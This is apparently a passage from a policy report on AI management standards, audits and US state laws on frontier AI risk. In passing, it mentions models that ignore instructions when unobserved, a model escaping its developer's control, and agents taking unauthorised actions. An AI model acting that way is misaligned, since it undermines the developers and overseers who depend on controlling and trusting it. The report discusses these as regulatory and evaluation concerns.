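Google's certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud. These are all products, and the list does not mention the research and training that produce new Gemini models. Customers therefore should not assume that an auditor has examined how Google decides whether to train a more dangerous model.

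The scope of Anthropic's certificate is harder to establish. Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified "our AI management system". An Anthropic help page lists the certificate among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work, and Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives no scope. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that some accredited certificates cover model development as well as products. Anthropic offers its certificate through its online Trust Center, and anyone relying on it should check the scope there.

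OpenAI probably does not have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA lists it among the holders. Companies tend to advertise these credentials, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, does not mention the standard. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* listed four other ISO certificates in November, on security and privacy.

Published audit results reveal little about how demanding the audits were. IBM obtained a certificate for its Granite language models in under three months with no nonconformities, according to Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. Microsoft 365 Copilot has also had two consecutive audits with no nonconformities (Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*). These results could reflect very good AI management or undemanding audits. Companies also choose and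 pay the bodies that certify them, which gives those bodies a commercial reason not to be too strict.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a different kind of audit, in which qualified outsiders examine a developer's technical systems as well as its practices. They could test whether a model's filters stop requests about pathogens, whereas an ISO 42001 auditor might only confirm that the company has a procedure for testing filters. The paper grades audits by how much assurance they provide. For now, it recommends the first level, AAL-1, for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the leading part of it. It acknowledges that such audits work much better alongside whistleblower protection, clear liability and transparency rules, since auditors need significant claims to verify.

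### Laws that reward good practice and laws that name catastrophe

Some US states have used general frameworks to give legal protection to companies with sound risk management of any kind, while others have used them to require frontier developers to deal with catastrophic risk specifically.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the best-known example of the first approach. It required companies to take reasonable care when they used AI for important decisions about consumers. They could demonstrate that care by maintaining a risk-management programme consistent with the AI RMF, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. ISO/IEC 42001 was another option, according to LawFuel.

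That provision no longer exists. The governor signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, which will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). The new law focuses on transparency and consumer rights. It drops the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the affirmative defences (legal grounds for avoiding liability), according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Colorado companies that adopted the AI RMF mainly for legal protection no longer have that reason to keep using it.

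Texas law still gives legal weight to NIST's work. Under the state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can avoid liability for a violation it discovers through its own internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The profile lists 212 suggested actions but sets no minimum, so a court might have to decide how many are enough for substantial compliance.

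The Texan defence also does little to reduce catastrophic risk. The act mostly prohibits developing or deploying AI with intent to cause certain harms, such as self-harm or unlawful discrimination. A developer whose model unintentionally helped a terrorist would probably not have violated the act, and so would not need the defence.

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, takes the second approach. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

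- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or certain serious crimes by the model without meaningful human oversight;
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers misuse and loss of control. It would not cover a shared flaw that made hospital systems fail across a state, however many people died, unless the model had also done one of the things the definition lists.

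SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices, but does not make any general framework compulsory. A developer could name the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 and explain that it uses a few parts of each. It must also describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but the law does not set those thresholds or an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

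Developers have to comply with what they publish, which gives them a reason to promise less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. Publication may matter more than the fine, since employees, journalists and other governments can compare a company's conduct with what it published.

New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement from 2028.

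| Law | Role of general frameworks | Does it address catastrophic risk by name? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | Following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 helped to show reasonable care | No |
| Texas's 2025 act | Substantial compliance with NIST's profile supports a defence | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers describe how they incorporate standards | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Yes |

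Audits would address one of the main weaknesses in California's approach, where a developer must describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't have to give them any particular role. If auditors check a developer only against its own safety framework, they can find that it broke its commitments, but not that the limits it set were reckless. A regulator could fix this by setting the limits.

In the European Union, a company can be legally presumed to comply if it follows a standard that the European Commission has formally recognised. ISO/IEC 42001 does not have that status. European standards bodies published the first standard written for the AI Act in July 2026, according to CEPA, but it covers quality management for high-risk applications such as those used in hiring. Frontier developers rely mainly on the Code of Practice instead.

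### Who should have to prove what?

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should have to prove it is safe. A regulator would name the categories of risk and set a limit for each. Developers would then have to present evidence that their activities stay below every limit. The AI RMF, by contrast, lets companies set their own limits or ignore the framework.

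The paper's illustrative limits include one in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and one in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. It does not give a period for these figures or specify whether they apply to each model. If the limit for biological weapons applied to each model, and the industry released 50 such models a year, the total risk could reach about one in 2,000 a year. A regulator would have to settle both points before applying the limits.

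Wasil and colleagues want several kinds of evidence, because a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. In one test they suggest, a developer receives up to 100 models that give identical answers to a set of questions. Some of the models have learned to ignore instructions when nobody is paying attention, and the developer has to identify them by examining their internal workings. A regulator could also ask for evidence of good security, a strong safety culture and plans for emergencies.

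Much of the technical evidence did not exist when they wrote. They knew of no finding from research on models' internal mechanisms that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and they described few formal guarantees of safety for frontier systems. A strict version of their rule would therefore have stopped developers from training the most capable models until the science improved. Supporters would consider that the purpose of the rule, but opponents could reply that a standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban and would sacrifice large medical and scientific benefits.

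*ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) describes a letter of 13 February 2026 that makes the industry's case for voluntary guidance. In it, the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to preserve the core structure of the AI RMF when it revises the text. They wrote that the framework works because it is "robust, flexible, voluntary and risk-based". They also valued its common language and its usefulness across jurisdictions, and said that companies had invested heavily in implementing it.

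These are good arguments for a bank, because it already faces financial regulators, its AI systems differ from a software company's, and rewriting its procedures whenever federal policy changes would be expensive. The arguments are much weaker for a frontier developer, because flexibility is most valuable to the company that wants to take the most risk. The letter, as the journal reports it, does not discuss catastrophic risk.

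The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Wasil and colleagues also credit NIST with introducing a common language for risk, and they limit their proposal to advanced AI. Evan Murphy, one of the group, co-wrote the Berkeley profile, which supplements the AI RMF. A government could keep the framework voluntary for banks and still impose binding limits on a few developers.

It is harder to settle what should happen when nobody can estimate a risk reliably. A voluntary framework lets the developer proceed unless it decides from its own tests to stop, whereas affirmative safety makes it wait until it has persuaded a regulator that the model is safe enough. Leaving the decision to the developer suits ordinary products, whose makers can learn from mistakes, but requiring a regulator's approval is safer for a model that might enable a pandemic. The regulator could reasonably start with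 a looser limit than one in 100,000 and tighten it as the evidence improves.

### Adoption and effect

There is limited evidence on how many organisations use these standards. *LAAF* (2026) finds that adoption evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 "remains thin", since accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. The associations call the AI RMF "the cornerstone of trustworthy AI development", but they have an interest in keeping it, and the journal's report of their letter includes no count of users. A count would also be hard to interpret, because each company can choose how many of the 72 outcomes to pursue.

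Evidence that these frameworks reduce harm is missing. NIST left the question of whether the AI RMF does so to future evaluations. For ISO/IEC 42001, *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, in logistics and in clinical settings, that report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust. A certificate can improve a company's reputation even if its systems are no safer.

Comparing incident counts at certified and uncertified developers would not show whether certification reduces risk, because the counts also depend on how well each developer monitors its agents. Anthropic had been certified for over a year when it disclosed unauthorised actions by its agents in 2026. OpenAI, which does not list the certificate, also disclosed some.

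A more useful study would have independent testers send the same kinds of dangerous requests to a developer's models before and after certification. If the share that got past the safeguards fell from 5% to 2.5%, about 900 requests in each round would usually be enough to detect the change. The developer might have improved its safeguards for unrelated reasons, so the testers would also need to test some developers that never sought a certificate, for comparison.
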